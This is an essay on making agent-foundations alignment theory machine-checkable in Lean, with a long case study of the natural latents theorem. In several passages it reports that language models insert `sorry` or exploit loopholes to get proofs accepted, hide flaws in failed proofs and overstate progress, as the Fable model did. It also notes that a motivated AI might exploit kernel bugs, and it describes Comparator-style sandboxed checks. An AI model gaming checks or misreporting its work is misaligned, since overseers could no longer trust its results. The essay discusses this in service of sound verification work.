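# Making formal alignment theory machine-checkable so that AI provers can extend it

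## The proposal and the tools it depends on

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that act as people intend, including systems more capable than the people who build them. Most alignment researchers run experiments on existing models. A smaller group uses mathematics and philosophy to look for definitions and theorems that answer questions such as what an agent is, what it means to hold a belief about a sum before working it out, and when two observers of the same world will arrive at the same concepts. This work is usually called agent foundations. It includes the learning-theoretic agenda of Vanessa Kosoy, who wants to base alignment on a mathematical theory of learning agents.

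Some of these researchers propose writing the definitions and results of their theories in a proof assistant, software that checks mathematical proofs mechanically, because AI systems are becoming very good at finding proofs. Once a theory is in code, an AI system can work on its open questions and a program can check any proofs it finds. When a theory exists only in prose, someone must first settle what each term means and then check every proof by hand. A handful of alignment theories now have such code in some form, but several important ones have none.

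### What a proof assistant checks

In a proof assistant people write definitions, statements and proofs as code, and the software checks every step of every proof. Several such programs exist. Most of the work in alignment theory uses Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*. Mathematicians call the job of writing ordinary mathematics in such a language formalization, and autoformalization when an AI system does the writing. Here is a complete piece of Lean, lightly adapted from the MIT lecture notes of Freer and Subramanian (2026), *Lean*:

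```
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1
theorem three_is_odd : odd 3 :=
  ⟨1, by decide⟩
```

The top line defines a property, `odd`, which a natural number n has when n = 2k + 1 for some k. The middle line states that 3 has this property. The bottom line proves it by setting k = 1 and telling Lean to confirm by calculation that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1.

Lean treats a statement as a type, in the programmer's sense of a kind of data, and a proof as an item of that type. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks a proof by checking that the item has the right type, which is routine work for a computer.

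The kernel checks whether the proof establishes the theorem, and it also processes the other two lines. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, lists both definitions and theorems among the declarations the kernel handles, and an ill-formed definition will produce an error. But the software does not compare `odd` with the ordinary notion of an odd number. An author who typed `n = 2 * k` by mistake would get no error for that line, and could go on to prove that 4 is "odd". Faithfulness is the agreement between a formal statement and what its author meant, and people have to check it by reading.

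Lean is attractive for work with AI because a proof is much easier to check than to find. Freer and Subramanian compare a Lean proof to a cryptographic certificate, since the search that produced it can be complicated and unreliable as long as a small trusted checker accepts the result. That checker, Lean's reference kernel, is about 8,000 lines of C++. It does not include tactics, the shortcuts that Lean users use to write proofs. Every tactic has to produce a finished proof for the kernel to check, so a bug in a tactic does not endanger the soundness of the system, as Lean's documentation explains. The kernel also checks the proofs produced by an AI prover (an AI system that searches for proofs), so the prover can be wrong nine times in ten and still be useful.

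A Lean file can compile without proving its theorem, either by mistake or because someone cheated. The word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and a file that contains it still compiles. Freer and Subramanian warn that language models will insert it, or exploit some other loophole, to get their code to compile. A command that prints the axioms behind a theorem reveals a use of `sorry`, because a complete proof relies on at most three standard axioms. For harder cases, The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends Comparator. The manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately malicious ones, and it lists "unaligned AI" among the situations that call for the strictest check. A person writes the intended statement in a trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, exports it, replays it outside the sandbox through the Lean kernel or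 an independently written checker, and confirms that the theorem matches the one in the trusted file.

Even then, users have to trust Lean's logic, the sandbox, Comparator's own code and whoever wrote the trusted file, and to assume that no bug affects all the checkers at once. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that kernel bugs have in the past allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining weaknesses. But Aaronson also reports that, as of 20 November 2026, nobody had needed to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had been retracted or needed to be.

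Almost everyone who works in Lean builds on Mathlib, the shared community library, which in March 2026 held 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions from 772 contributors. Its coverage is uneven, and Freer and Subramanian observe that ambitious projects routinely have to build missing parts before they can even state their target theorem. A missing part can take more work than the theorem itself, and it may depend on other missing parts. Their example is de Finetti's theorem, a result about random sequences whose statistics stay the same when the order is shuffled. Its formalization took over 43,000 lines of Lean, mostly because Mathlib lacked the necessary measure theory, the mathematics underlying probability. The example is relevant to alignment because theories of agents and beliefs also rely on probability.

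### An exchange in 2021

The idea that AI could prove alignment theorems posed by people predates the current provers. In 2021, Kosoy took part in an online discussion with someone who had been halfway through a doctorate on software testing and verification before joining the AI company Anthropic. This person doubted that theorem-proving would do much for the safety of advanced AI, and offered $1,000 for a proof of something far easier. The proof had to bound how much changing the least significant bit of a single pixel could change the probability that a standard image-recognition network assigns to some digit. The network had to read handwritten digits with at least 99% accuracy, the proof could not involve running it, and the deadline was 2023. The same person was also willing to bet that nobody would prove anything comparable about a model the size of GPT-3 by 2040.

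Besides the difficulty, the doubter objected that even a successful proof would not help, because "a theorem is about the inside of your proof system". Identifying the people in a huge collection of atoms lies outside any such system, as do hardware attacks such as Rowhammer, in which repeatedly accessing one row of a memory chip flips bits in the next row.

Kosoy replied that the aim was a theory based on stated assumptions about the world and about humans, not theorems that include particular datasets. The assumptions about the world might be bounds on computational complexity or the existence of simple fundamental laws, and one about humans might be that they are approximately rational agents in some defined sense. Such a theory would offer mostly qualitative results, though experiments could make some of them quantitative. Kosoy granted that it would be only as good as its assumptions,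 but held that it would still be better than guesswork. The reply also anticipated the present proposal by suggesting that once researchers can at least state a theorem, they might try to make the AI itself prove it. Kosoy thought this could fail if the theorem were unprovable in practice or if there were no safe way to train an AI to prove theorems.

The doubter conceded that the ability to state theorems about general AI looked necessary, but insisted that it was nowhere near sufficient. Their remaining disagreement was over whether safety proofs about simplified models could give reliable guarantees about large networks with complicated behaviour. The doubter thought they could not. Kosoy saw theory as the start of a longer process in which researchers refine theoretical models with experimental data, engineers track where the models depart from reality, and many kinds of testing, including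 formal verification, come last.

Another participant found a trivial solution to the $1,000 problem. One could set the first layer of the network so that rounding in the computer's arithmetic turns every pixel value up to 127 into 0 and every value from 128 upwards into 1. In binary, 127 is 01111111 and 128 is 10000000, so changing the last bit never moves a pixel across the threshold, and the largest possible change in the output is zero. The doubter was happy to pay if the construction worked, but noted that it bore little resemblance to any safety proof people care about. That objection seems fair, and the example also shows that someone can answer a precise question without teaching people what they wanted to learn.

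Formalization does not answer the objection about transfer. A theorem about idealized agents is still about idealized agents after the kernel has accepted it, and anyone who thinks such theorems are useless has no reason to want them in Lean. The provers of 2026 have weakened Kosoy's worry about theorems that nobody can prove in practice. The kernel only partly addresses Kosoy's other worry, about safe training. It lets people rely on a proof from a prover they do not trust, but it does not make training that prover safe.

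### The December 2024 post

*Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, a forum post from December 2024, turned the 2021 aside into a plan with a deadline. It disputes an opinion its author had encountered among AI safety researchers, that theoretical work is promising if powerful AI is a long way off and less relevant if it is near. Its reason is that AI abilities do not all advance at the same rate.

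The post argues that formal proof provides an unusually clean training signal because a checker either accepts a proof or does not. That suits reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for outputs that succeed. As evidence, the post cites AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean and had performed, with caveats, at silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It also cites OpenAI's o3 model, which had just made a large jump on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematical questions. The author therefore expected AI systems to write proofs at a near-superhuman level within months, while still being comparatively poor at long-term planning. During that window, a researcher could consult the equivalent of a star doctoral student on demand, and the bottleneck could shift from solving problems to posing them well.

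The author asks the community to formalize the quantities and question statements of every field that theoretical AI safety touches, so that people agree on definitions before strong provers are available. He also asks each researcher to prepare a bank of 100 to 1,000 questions, so that people don't spend a week or two deciding what to ask once a strong prover is released. Proofs of known theorems can stay on paper, but the author wants new results to be formally verified, because almost all models of the time hid or played down the flaws in proofs they could not complete, and he expected this to become harder to detect as models improved.

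According to the post, the community had two to three months to prepare. That estimate was much too short, and one sympathetic reader thought at the time that the window might last several years. An AI system that relies on Lean won a gold medal at the Olympiad in 2025, and proofs of famous open problems followed in 2026. So AI systems did become as good at proofs as the post forecast, but more than a year later than it predicted. The forecast about planning matters more to the proposal, because a system that can plan well might also write the definitions itself, and then waiting would take less work than hurrying.

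The plan ran into a more basic problem before that. When a reader asked what the question bank looked like so far, the author answered that it did not exist, because the language in which to ask the questions did not exist. After the post, the author had spent a few weeks learning Lean and found that the Lean community had not formalized most of the necessary objects, including probabilistic networks, computational complexity and Nash equilibria (combinations of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone). The author started a library to supply them, but it quickly grew beyond what one person could handle, and the author was an undergraduate whose winter break had ended. At the end of the comment, the author offered to talk through the work with anyone who wanted to continue it and expressed some exasperation that no crash programme was under way.

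Writing down definitions in Lean takes more work than it sounds, and this is a more general obstacle than one student's spare time. Definitions rest on other definitions, as the de Finetti project found, and they also tend to contain proofs. A probability distribution over a finite set, for example, is a list of weights together with a proof that the weights add up to one, so nobody can define a particular distribution this way without supplying the proof. The gaps have also been slow to close. Fifteen months after the post, Freer and Subramanian still described Lean as behind two other proof assistants, Rocq and Isabelle, in complexity theory. They pointed to one recent contribution of roughly 24,000 lines, which verified that certain problems are among the hardest in their complexity classes, and to CSLib, a project to give computer science what Mathlib gives mathematics.

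### AI provers in late 2026

By late 2026 AI provers are solving problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, often delivering a Lean proof along with the prose. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that limits how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value. Anthropic's models had produced the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. On 23 November Anthropic, and later the same day OpenAI, released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, both with Lean versions. This problem is an algebraic relative of P versus NP, which is still open, and concerns two functions of an n × n table of numbers. The determinant adds up products of entries, some with a plus sign and some with a minus, while the permanent adds up the same products with plus signs only. A computer can find the determinant using a number of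 additions and multiplications polynomial in n. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent requires at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) of them, for some constant c > 0, which eventually exceeds every polynomial; OpenAI's proof has the exponent 5/4 in place of 4/3, as Aaronson reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called it the most important result of the year in the field, "for now". Fortnow had written in 2022 that an AI able to fill in and verify the details of an informal research paper was still a long way off, and admitted in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) to having failed to imagine that AI would find the proofs themselves in under five years.

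### Three versions of the proposal

Formalizing alignment theory can mean quite different amounts of work. The smallest version is to agree on what the terms mean and write only those definitions in Lean. The Riemann hypothesis shows why this is useful. Its statement was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it, so when the 17-million-line proof arrived, nobody had to read it to learn what it established. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers made a file that imports only Mathlib and isolates the statement, and how two independent tools, including Comparator, confirmed that the theorem in the new library was exactly that one. The communities certified both the statement and the proof within about a day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*,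 ran separate checks and found that the main theorems used only the three standard axioms and that independently written kernels accepted the whole proof.

Alignment theory can hope for only part of the same convenience. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis had been fixed for more than 150 years, and the field had plenty of experts to read the Lean version. A new definition of an agent may have only a few competent readers, and its author may want to change it next year.

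A more ambitious version adds the open questions. In Lean this takes little extra work once the definitions exist, because an open question is a theorem with `sorry` in place of its proof. This question bank can also serve as the trusted file that Comparator needs to check the answers. OpenAI has already used something like a question bank for mathematics at large. It posed about 4,000 major open problems to an internal model and got results on 372 of them, which it released in October 2026 and described in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 63% of these results were full solutions, another 27% settled special cases, and 42% came with a complete Lean certificate. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

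That makes about 234 full solutions, or roughly 6% of the problems posed. At the same rate, a bank of 1,000 questions would return around sixty answers, and a bank of 100 only six. This comparison is loose. The rate could be higher for a researcher's working questions, because many of them have never been seriously tried, whereas specialists had already failed on the problems in OpenAI's list. It could also be lower, because the established fields already had settled definitions and a large stock of known lemmas. A question bank is suited to asking whether a given algorithm meets a given bound, but not whether that bound captures anything one should want from a safe agent. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich makes the general point in the Simons Foundation's article that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, but people have to judge what is interesting.

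The full version is a library that contains the known theorems with their proofs. The December 2024 post treated this part as unnecessary, and its case is now stronger as far as effort is concerned. The Riemann hypothesis library depends directly only on Mathlib, so the AI system built whatever further mathematics the proof required. A prover that can do that can presumably reconstruct the known results of a young theory as needed.

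Still, old proofs can be used to test the definitions, which the post did not consider. Freer and Subramanian advise anyone who writes a formal definition to prove a few simple facts about it as a sanity check, and to have someone else read it. If a theorem that everyone in the field believes turns out to be false under the formal definition, either the definition or the field is wrong, and it is better to find out which before an AI prover spends a month building on that definition. Proofs in a library also make a theory easier to revise. Freer and Subramanian relay an example from the mathematician Terence Tao, in which someone improves a constant in a bound from 12 to 11. They change the number in the code, and Lean flags exactly the later steps that need another look. For a theory whose definitions are still changing, this may be more useful than certainty about results its authors already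 trust.

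## Natural latents: a failed proof replaced by a machine-checked one

In August 2026 David Lorell published a Lean proof of a theorem that Lorell and John Wentworth had announced a year earlier with a faulty proof. The two work in agent foundations on the question of when different minds looking at the same world will arrive at the same concepts. They call their candidate for such a shared concept a natural latent. Natural latents have a strict definition and a looser one, and the theorem makes the two nearly interchangeable.

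### What natural latents are for

A latent variable is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain observations. Suppose X is whether a bathroom mirror is foggy and Y is whether a person in the room has goosebumps. The room's temperature could be a latent variable, since it helps predict both. Formally, one defines a latent variable for X and Y by giving the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of X and Y.

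*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) defines a latent over two variables, X and Y, as natural if it meets two conditions. The mediation condition is that X and Y are independent given the latent. The redundancy condition is that the latent can be worked out from either X or Y alone. The paper's standard example is a gas in thermal equilibrium, with X and Y as the detailed states of two well-separated chunks. Either chunk reveals the temperature, and someone who knows the temperature learns nothing about one chunk by examining the other.

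To see why these conditions matter, suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about X and Y but may explain them with different latents. All that Alice knows about Bob's latent is that it satisfies mediation. She wants a guarantee that her own latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, because then anyone who can read Bob's concepts can recover hers. If Alice is a human and Bob is an AI system, this would guarantee that the human's concept can be recovered from the AI's.

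Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice has this guarantee exactly when her latent is natural. The argument is short when the conditions hold perfectly. If Alice's latent is natural, she can compute it from X alone or from Y alone and get the same answer. Given Bob's latent, X and Y are independent, so the two results are independent as well as equal. Only a constant can be independent of itself, so Bob's latent must determine Alice's. Conversely, Bob could use X or Y itself as his latent, since either one trivially satisfies mediation. For the guarantee to cover those cases, Alice's latent must be a function of X and also a function of Y, which is the redundancy condition.

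### Two error sums

Real observations rarely satisfy the conditions perfectly, so the theory measures the error with quantities from information theory. The entropy H(X) is the average number of bits needed to report X, and H(X|Y) is the average number needed when the listener already knows Y. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the reduction, H(X) − H(X|Y), and I(X;Y|V) is the same reduction when the listener already knows V.

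The looser definition gives a stochastic natural latent, V, with a total error of

I(X;Y|V) + I(V;X|Y) + I(V;Y|X).

The first term is the failure of mediation. The other two are small when X and Y carry nearly the same information about V, even if neither determines V. For example, a person might learn the same thing about the bathroom's temperature from the mirror as from their skin, but neither gives the exact temperature.

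The stricter definition gives a deterministic natural latent, Γ, with a total error of

I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y).

Here the last two terms are small only if X and Y each nearly determine Γ on their own. In the bathroom, Γ might be whether the temperature is low enough to fog the mirror, if goosebumps appear at about the same temperatures. The two sums are equal for a latent that is a function of X and Y together, with no randomness of its own, so the difference between them measures what a latent can gain from randomness.

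The guarantee of translation can fail when latents are allowed to be random. Alice could attach a private coin toss to a good latent. The stochastic error would not change, because the coin has nothing to do with X or Y, but no function of Bob's latent could recover the coin. Wentworth and Lorell had used stochastic latents in an earlier paper, which they called mediocre in the post that accompanied *Natural Latents*, largely because everything in it needed an awkward caveat. They preferred deterministic latents but worried about losing generality.

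They therefore wanted to prove that the smallest deterministic error is at most C times the smallest stochastic error, where C is the same for all X and Y. Then anyone who found a good stochastic latent would know that a good deterministic one existed too.

### The proof with constant 9

In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof, adding that a constant of 2 or 3 would be fine. In August they closed the bounty with their own proof, which had a constant of 9. The proof appears in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), where ∃ means "there exists". They had been stuck on the problem for most of the time between April and August, and they expected the result to be the foundation for almost all their later work on natural latents.

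The proof started from a stochastic latent V and replaced it with one resampled from the distribution of V given Y alone. The resampled latent depends on X only through Y, so one of its redundancy errors is exactly zero. The proof then improved this latent until no error could be reduced without increasing another. It showed that, at that point, any two values of the latent compatible with the same value of Y must give exactly the same predictions about X. Merging all such values leaves a latent that is a deterministic function of Y. In the bathroom example, this would merge the temperatures into roughly two groups, those at which the mirror fogs and those at which it does not.

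All of this depended on a lemma that resampling does not make the other errors much worse, which Wentworth and Lorell had proved separately in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025). They measured error with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P. For these conditions it equals the mutual informations above. But KL divergence does not behave like a distance, because knowing that P is near Q and Q is near R does not give a simple bound on how far P is from R.

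The lemma got around this by scaling down the errors. Replacing V with a latent that equals V with some small probability and is otherwise blank reduces every error by the same factor, so a bound that holds for tiny errors must hold for errors of any size. The argument was that, for tiny errors, KL divergence is approximately twice the squared ordinary distance between the square roots of the probabilities, and ordinary distances can be added up. The route from the starting point to the end had three legs, each at most √ε long in suitable units, so its total length was at most 3√ε, and squaring that gives 9ε.

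### How the proof failed

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood were studying the proof to practice working with natural latents and see if they could improve the constant. After about 20 hours, they found that the approximation was invalid. It requires the ratio of the two probabilities to be close to 1 for each outcome, and shrinking the errors doesn't bring that ratio closer to 1.

Their counterexample to this step uses distributions with two outcomes. Suppose P gives the rarer outcome a probability of z, and Q gives it a millionth of z. When z is small, the true KL divergence is about 12.8z (using natural logarithms), but the approximation gives about 2z. Both figures shrink as z does, and the true one stays more than six times as large. The discrepancy grows without limit as the ratio between the two probabilities increases.

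The lemma itself was also false. Gillen and Harwood first found a case in which the error grew more than tenfold, and then, with Lorell's help, a family of cases in which it grows without bound. A reader later suggested an intuitive reason. The lemma assumes that errors are small on average under the original distribution, but its conclusion takes the average under the resampled one, which can put a lot of weight on outcomes that were very rare in the original.

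Both pairs of researchers had already seen numerical evidence against the lemma and dismissed it. Wentworth and Lorell had found similar counterexamples and attributed them to numerical error. One of their critics spent a full day looking for a bug in his code, because he and his colleague had worked through the proof and felt sure of every step. The software library they used for precise arithmetic did have a bug, but it did not explain the counterexamples. Using the approximation in a Lean proof would have required a proof that the leftover terms vanish, and they do not.

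Wentworth and Lorell accepted the finding and gave a more than 80% chance that it was fatal to a large part of their theory. *Natural Latents* had come out in September, after the proof was announced and before it collapsed. The paper's guarantee for Alice and Bob did not depend on the failed theorem. But the paper had switched to deterministic latents because of that theorem, and Wentworth and Lorell could no longer be sure that the switch preserved full generality.

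### Ten months of attempted repairs

Within about two weeks, Lorell had a working version of the lemma that used a different measure of error. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint. The square root of this average is a true distance, so the proof can add up the distances between successive distributions. Resampling then makes one error zero and leaves each of the others at no more than five times the sum of the original three. Lorell was unsure whether to rebuild the theory on this measure. KL divergence has a clear meaning, since it measures how much worse we predict the world when we use the wrong distribution, and it would be odd to give it up just because a proof works better without it.

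Gillen and Harwood kept trying to prove the original conjecture. Harwood explains in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* that they started from two very simple deterministic latents. A constant latent has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is I(X;Y). A latent that copies X has no mediation error, and X determines it, so its only error is H(X|Y). Similarly, a latent that copies Y has an error of H(Y|X). So there is always a deterministic latent whose total error equals the smallest of these three quantities.

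For example, let X be a fair coin toss, and let Y be a copy of X that is wrong with probability q = 0.1. Then H(X|Y) and H(Y|X) are both about 0.469 bits, and I(X;Y) is about 0.531 bits. Using a copy of either variable as the latent therefore gives a slightly smaller error than using a constant. When q is above about 0.11, the constant gives the smaller error because X and Y share less information.

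The pair hoped to show that the smallest error among these simple latents is at most a fixed multiple of any stochastic latent's error. That would have proved the conjecture, but a reader gave a counterexample. Let X and Y be strings of 2k random bits that agree on the first k bits and are independent on the rest. The shared half is a natural latent with zero error, while the constant and both copies each have an error of k bits.

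*Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (Gillen and Harwood, January 2026) came close to proving that the deterministic error is at most about 1.82 times the stochastic error when X and Y each have two equally likely values. Gillen and Harwood had an exact formula for what appeared to be the best stochastic latent and had shown that no small change could improve it, but they had not ruled out a better one elsewhere. Searches over other distributions with two values per variable found no ratio above 1.82, and the largest reliable ratios with three values were about 1.79. They warned that searches with more values often got stuck on latents that were not the best available. They had no promising approach to a general proof, and suggested that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem in the next year or two.

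### The proof in Lean

It took seven months. Lorell spent about a month trying out ways to use frontier language models for formalization and proof in Lean, a method that turned out to be roughly that of an organization called Resolution. On 11 August 2026 Lorell announced a complete Lean proof of the following statement. There is a number C such that, for any X and Y with finitely many values and any joint distribution, some function Γ of X and Y satisfies

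I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ C × [I(X;Y|V) + I(V;X|Y) + I(V;Y|X)]

for every latent V. The proof works with C = 1771.

The new theorem is stronger than the one whose proof failed, except that its constant is 1771 instead of 9. It drops the 2025 proof's assumption that every combination of values has a positive probability. The constants are not quite comparable, because the old proof started from a common limit on each of the three stochastic errors and the new one uses their sum, but this can account for only a small part of the difference.

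The theorem was also convenient to formalize. The variables take finitely many values, so entropy is a finite sum of logarithms and the statement needs none of the measure theory that took up most of the de Finetti project. A competent reader can check the statement without looking at the proof.

One participant in the online discussion of the proof had a team of OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Opus models look for exploits and compare the Lean statement with the intended theorem. They found nothing wrong. This is weak evidence on its own because, as another participant noted, a model that reads another model's cheating might be influenced to cheat too. A human reader then read the main statement and the definitions behind it and thought they were correct.

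The best check came from someone who had been working on the same conjecture and had already written a formal statement of it in Lean, without AI and before Lorell's announcement. Lorell's files, with a little extra code to connect the two formulations, also proved that version. This person ran the result through Comparator, a tool that tests a submitted proof against a trusted statement, and concluded that there was no need to trust any AI output. Because the two statements were written independently, a misstatement would probably have survived only if both contained it.

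Another researcher had spent about two weeks encouraging Anthropic's Fable model to prove the same theorem, and it reported success, also with a large constant. The researcher didn't trust the result and asked for a formal proof in Lean. For a week, the model found and patched flaws dozens of times and repeatedly reported that it needed only a couple more sessions. The researcher gave up, still unsure how much of the argument was valid. Without the request for a Lean proof, the argument might have been published in prose, and someone like Gillen or Harwood would have had to find the flaws.

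### From 1771 to below 7

A constant of 1771 is too big to be much use for small problems. When X and Y are fair coin tosses, at least one of the constant and copying latents has a total error of half a bit or less. The theorem can improve on that only if some stochastic latent has a total error below 0.5/1771, or about 0.0003 bits. The theorem is more useful for strings of thousands of bits, where both of these simple latents can have errors of a thousand bits or more. It would then guarantee a better deterministic latent whenever the stochastic error was below about half a bit.

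The proof was public, so other people could have their own models work on it. Fable soon reduced the constant from 1771 to 698. Claude Opus 5 rebuilt that version from scratch and confirmed that no `sorry` remained and that the proof used only the three standard axioms. It also found that the 698 bound was in a separate theorem, while the main theorems, which other people would import, still had 1771. Nothing was false, but anyone who cited the library's main result for the new constant would have been wrong.

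Later contributions lowered the constant to 517, then to 96 in another update to the Lean repository, and eventually to below 7. One spectator opened a prediction market on how low it would go by the end of September.

Others looked for lower bounds on C. A single distribution and one good stochastic latent for it are enough to prove such a bound. If every deterministic latent for that distribution has at least 1.9 times the stochastic latent's error, then C is at least 1.9. Lorell had repeatedly found a ratio of about 1.838 in testing and suspected that this was the true constant. A participant who doubted it offered to prove in Lean that the constant is greater than 1.9, and soon posted a repository with a lower bound of 1.948. The lower bound has since passed 2.

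The true constant therefore lies between 2 and 7. The numerical searches correctly indicated that the conjecture was true, but they slightly underestimated the constant. The ratio of 1.82 that Gillen and Harwood found for small variables is not the worst possible, and their warning about larger variables was justified. Their result for two equally likely values still relies on computer algebra with a gap in it and has not been proved in Lean.

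### A stricter version that is false

One participant disliked summing the errors, because a deterministic latent could have a much larger mediation error than V and make up for it with smaller redundancy errors. They wanted a theorem in which the mediation error of Γ is no larger than that of V, and the redundancy errors of Γ are at most a constant times those of V.

A different participant, who said the mathematics was over their head, posted a counterexample from Claude Opus 5. It uses the coin toss X and the copy Y that is wrong with probability q = 0.1. An independent random draw determines whether V reveals X, with probability λ = 0.1, or is blank. When V reveals X, no shared information between X and Y remains, and when V is blank, all 0.531 bits remain. The mediation error of V is therefore 0.9 × 0.531, or about 0.478 bits. The redundancy error I(V;X|Y) is 0.1 × 0.469, or about 0.047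 bits, and I(V;Y|X) is zero because Y gives no further information about V once X is known.

The next step is to look for a deterministic latent to match it. A constant has a mediation error of 0.531 bits, which is over the limit of 0.478, so the stricter version excludes it. Any other deterministic latent must give different labels to at least two of the four combinations of X and Y. These combinations form a square, with a row for each value of X and a column for each value of Y. If the two labels in a row differ, knowing X leaves some doubt about the label, which adds half of 0.469 bits to the error. The same goes for columns and Y. The rows and columns link the four combinations in a ring, and labels that change anywhere around a ring must change at least twice. At least two of the rows and columns therefore contain different labels, so the total error is at least 0.469 bits, which is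 exactly what copying X gives.

The smallest redundancy error among the permitted latents is therefore ten times that of V. With λ = 0.01 the factor would be a hundred, and in general it is 1/λ, so no constant works for every λ.

| Latent | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy errors (bits) | Sum (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V, which reveals X a tenth of the time | 0.478 | 0.047 | 0.525 |
| Constant | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |
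| Copy of X | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 |

The last column shows that copying X has a lower total error than V, so this example does not contradict Lorell's theorem, which is about sums of errors. V does well only under the stricter rule, because it can randomly mix two deterministic latents in any proportion, which a deterministic latent cannot do. If the rule allowed Γ 0.054 bits more mediation error than V, the constant would qualify, which would resolve the problem in this case.

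The participant who had proposed the stricter version agreed that it was false and began work on a weaker one. The counterexample fits on a page and, unlike the theorem, can be checked by anyone with a calculator, so nobody needed Lean to refute the stricter version.

Claude also suggested a stronger version of the theorem that avoids the difficulty, in which the mediation errors on both sides are multiplied by a weight w. Lorell's result is the case w = 1. It implies a version for any other positive weight, but with a constant that grows as w moves away from 1. Proving the theorem with a single constant for all positive weights would be a real advance.

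### Weak and strong redundancy

With three or more observables, redundancy can mean two things. A latent is strongly redundant if any one observable is enough to determine it, which is the definition in *Natural Latents*. It is weakly redundant if all but one of the observables are enough to determine it, whichever one is left out. Suppose two observables are independent coin tosses and a third records whether they match. Any two of the three determine both tosses, but no single one does, so a latent consisting of both tosses is weakly but not strongly redundant. With only two observables the definitions are equivalent, because leaving one out means determining the latent from the other alone.

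One participant, mainly using OpenAI's GPT 5.6, produced a Lean proof that extends the theorem to any number of observables, with a constant that depends on that number. The participant read the formal definitions and statements, was happy with them, and published the result. The participant later noticed, with some embarrassment, that the theorem was about weak natural latents instead of the intended strong ones, which Wentworth and Lorell have come to treat as the usual kind.

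The kernel accepted the proof because it was valid for the theorem as written. The weak version does not imply the strong one. It requires a weaker assumption about the stochastic latent, but the deterministic latent it guarantees is also weaker and might not be recoverable from a single observable.

Someone who knew the subject, had a particular theorem in mind and had checked the Lean statement for errors still missed the mistake. The original conjecture had been stated separately in advance, but nobody had done this for the extension. A check with the three coin tosses might also have caught the mistake, since the definition in the code would have accepted a latent that the author meant to exclude. The participant soon fixed this by updating the repository with Lean proofs for the weak version, the strong version and every version in between, in which one can lose a given number of observables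 and still recover the latent.

### A proof without an explanation

Lorell did not publish a prose version of the original proof, considering it too ugly to share. One reader asked why the problem had been so hard, and wondered whether a missing intermediate theory would make the proof short, or whether the conjecture itself was unnatural and only an equally unnatural argument could settle it. Lorell did not know, and had not studied the details of the proof very carefully. Lorell saw this as both a drawback and an advantage of formalizing the proof in Lean, since one can rely on the theorem without understanding the argument.

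The failed proof outlined how to get from a stochastic latent to a deterministic one by resampling, improving and merging. The first step was wrong, but the outline still suggested what to try on a new problem. The Lean proof, by contrast, establishes that a suitable Γ exists without giving a practical way to construct it. For finite variables, one could in principle try every way of grouping the combinations of X and Y. With three values each there are 21,147 groupings, which a computer can easily check. With four values each there are more than ten billion, and the search soon becomes infeasible as the number of values grows. Lorell listed a constructive proof and a simpler proof among the things still wanted.

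This is also why people kept working on the constant after the theorem was proved. When someone asked whether 500 would be materially better than 1771, a participant answered that a nearly optimal bound would probably come with a proof that reveals the structure of the problem. If the true value is about 2, a proof that gives 500 must use very loose estimates somewhere, and probably relies on mechanisms that have little to do with why the theorem holds. With an upper bound below 7 and a lower bound above 2, the estimates can't be nearly as loose. The proof may still be hard to read, since a model can improve a constant by adding complications as easily as by finding the right idea.

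Opinions differ on how much the theorem matters. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell thought they needed it for nearly everything, and in 2026 Lorell still described it as very useful. The participant who extended it to many observables used a great many tokens but little personal time, and did not think it particularly important to the study of natural abstractions compared with many other problems. The participant found it a fun challenge, and one of the trickier problems in the area with a precise mathematical form. Its form may partly explain the attention it received, because a conjecture with a precise statement and a number to improve is an ideal task for an AI prover, whether or not it is the most valuable thing to know. The researcher who had failed to get a proof out of Fable was waiting for one with a small constant, and promised to take as long as necessary to understand it.

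## Online prediction: an open question of Kosoy's answered by AI agents

In July 2026, Kosoy's *Stringological sequence prediction II*, a paper on algorithms that guess the next symbol of a sequence, left open how much longer a word's description can get when it is translated from one format into another. In November, Matthias Mayer, who works at the same laboratory, answered the question in *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss*, though the answer was not the one that would have helped Kosoy most. AI agents found the proofs and formalized them in Lean.

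### Why the agenda needs sequence predictors

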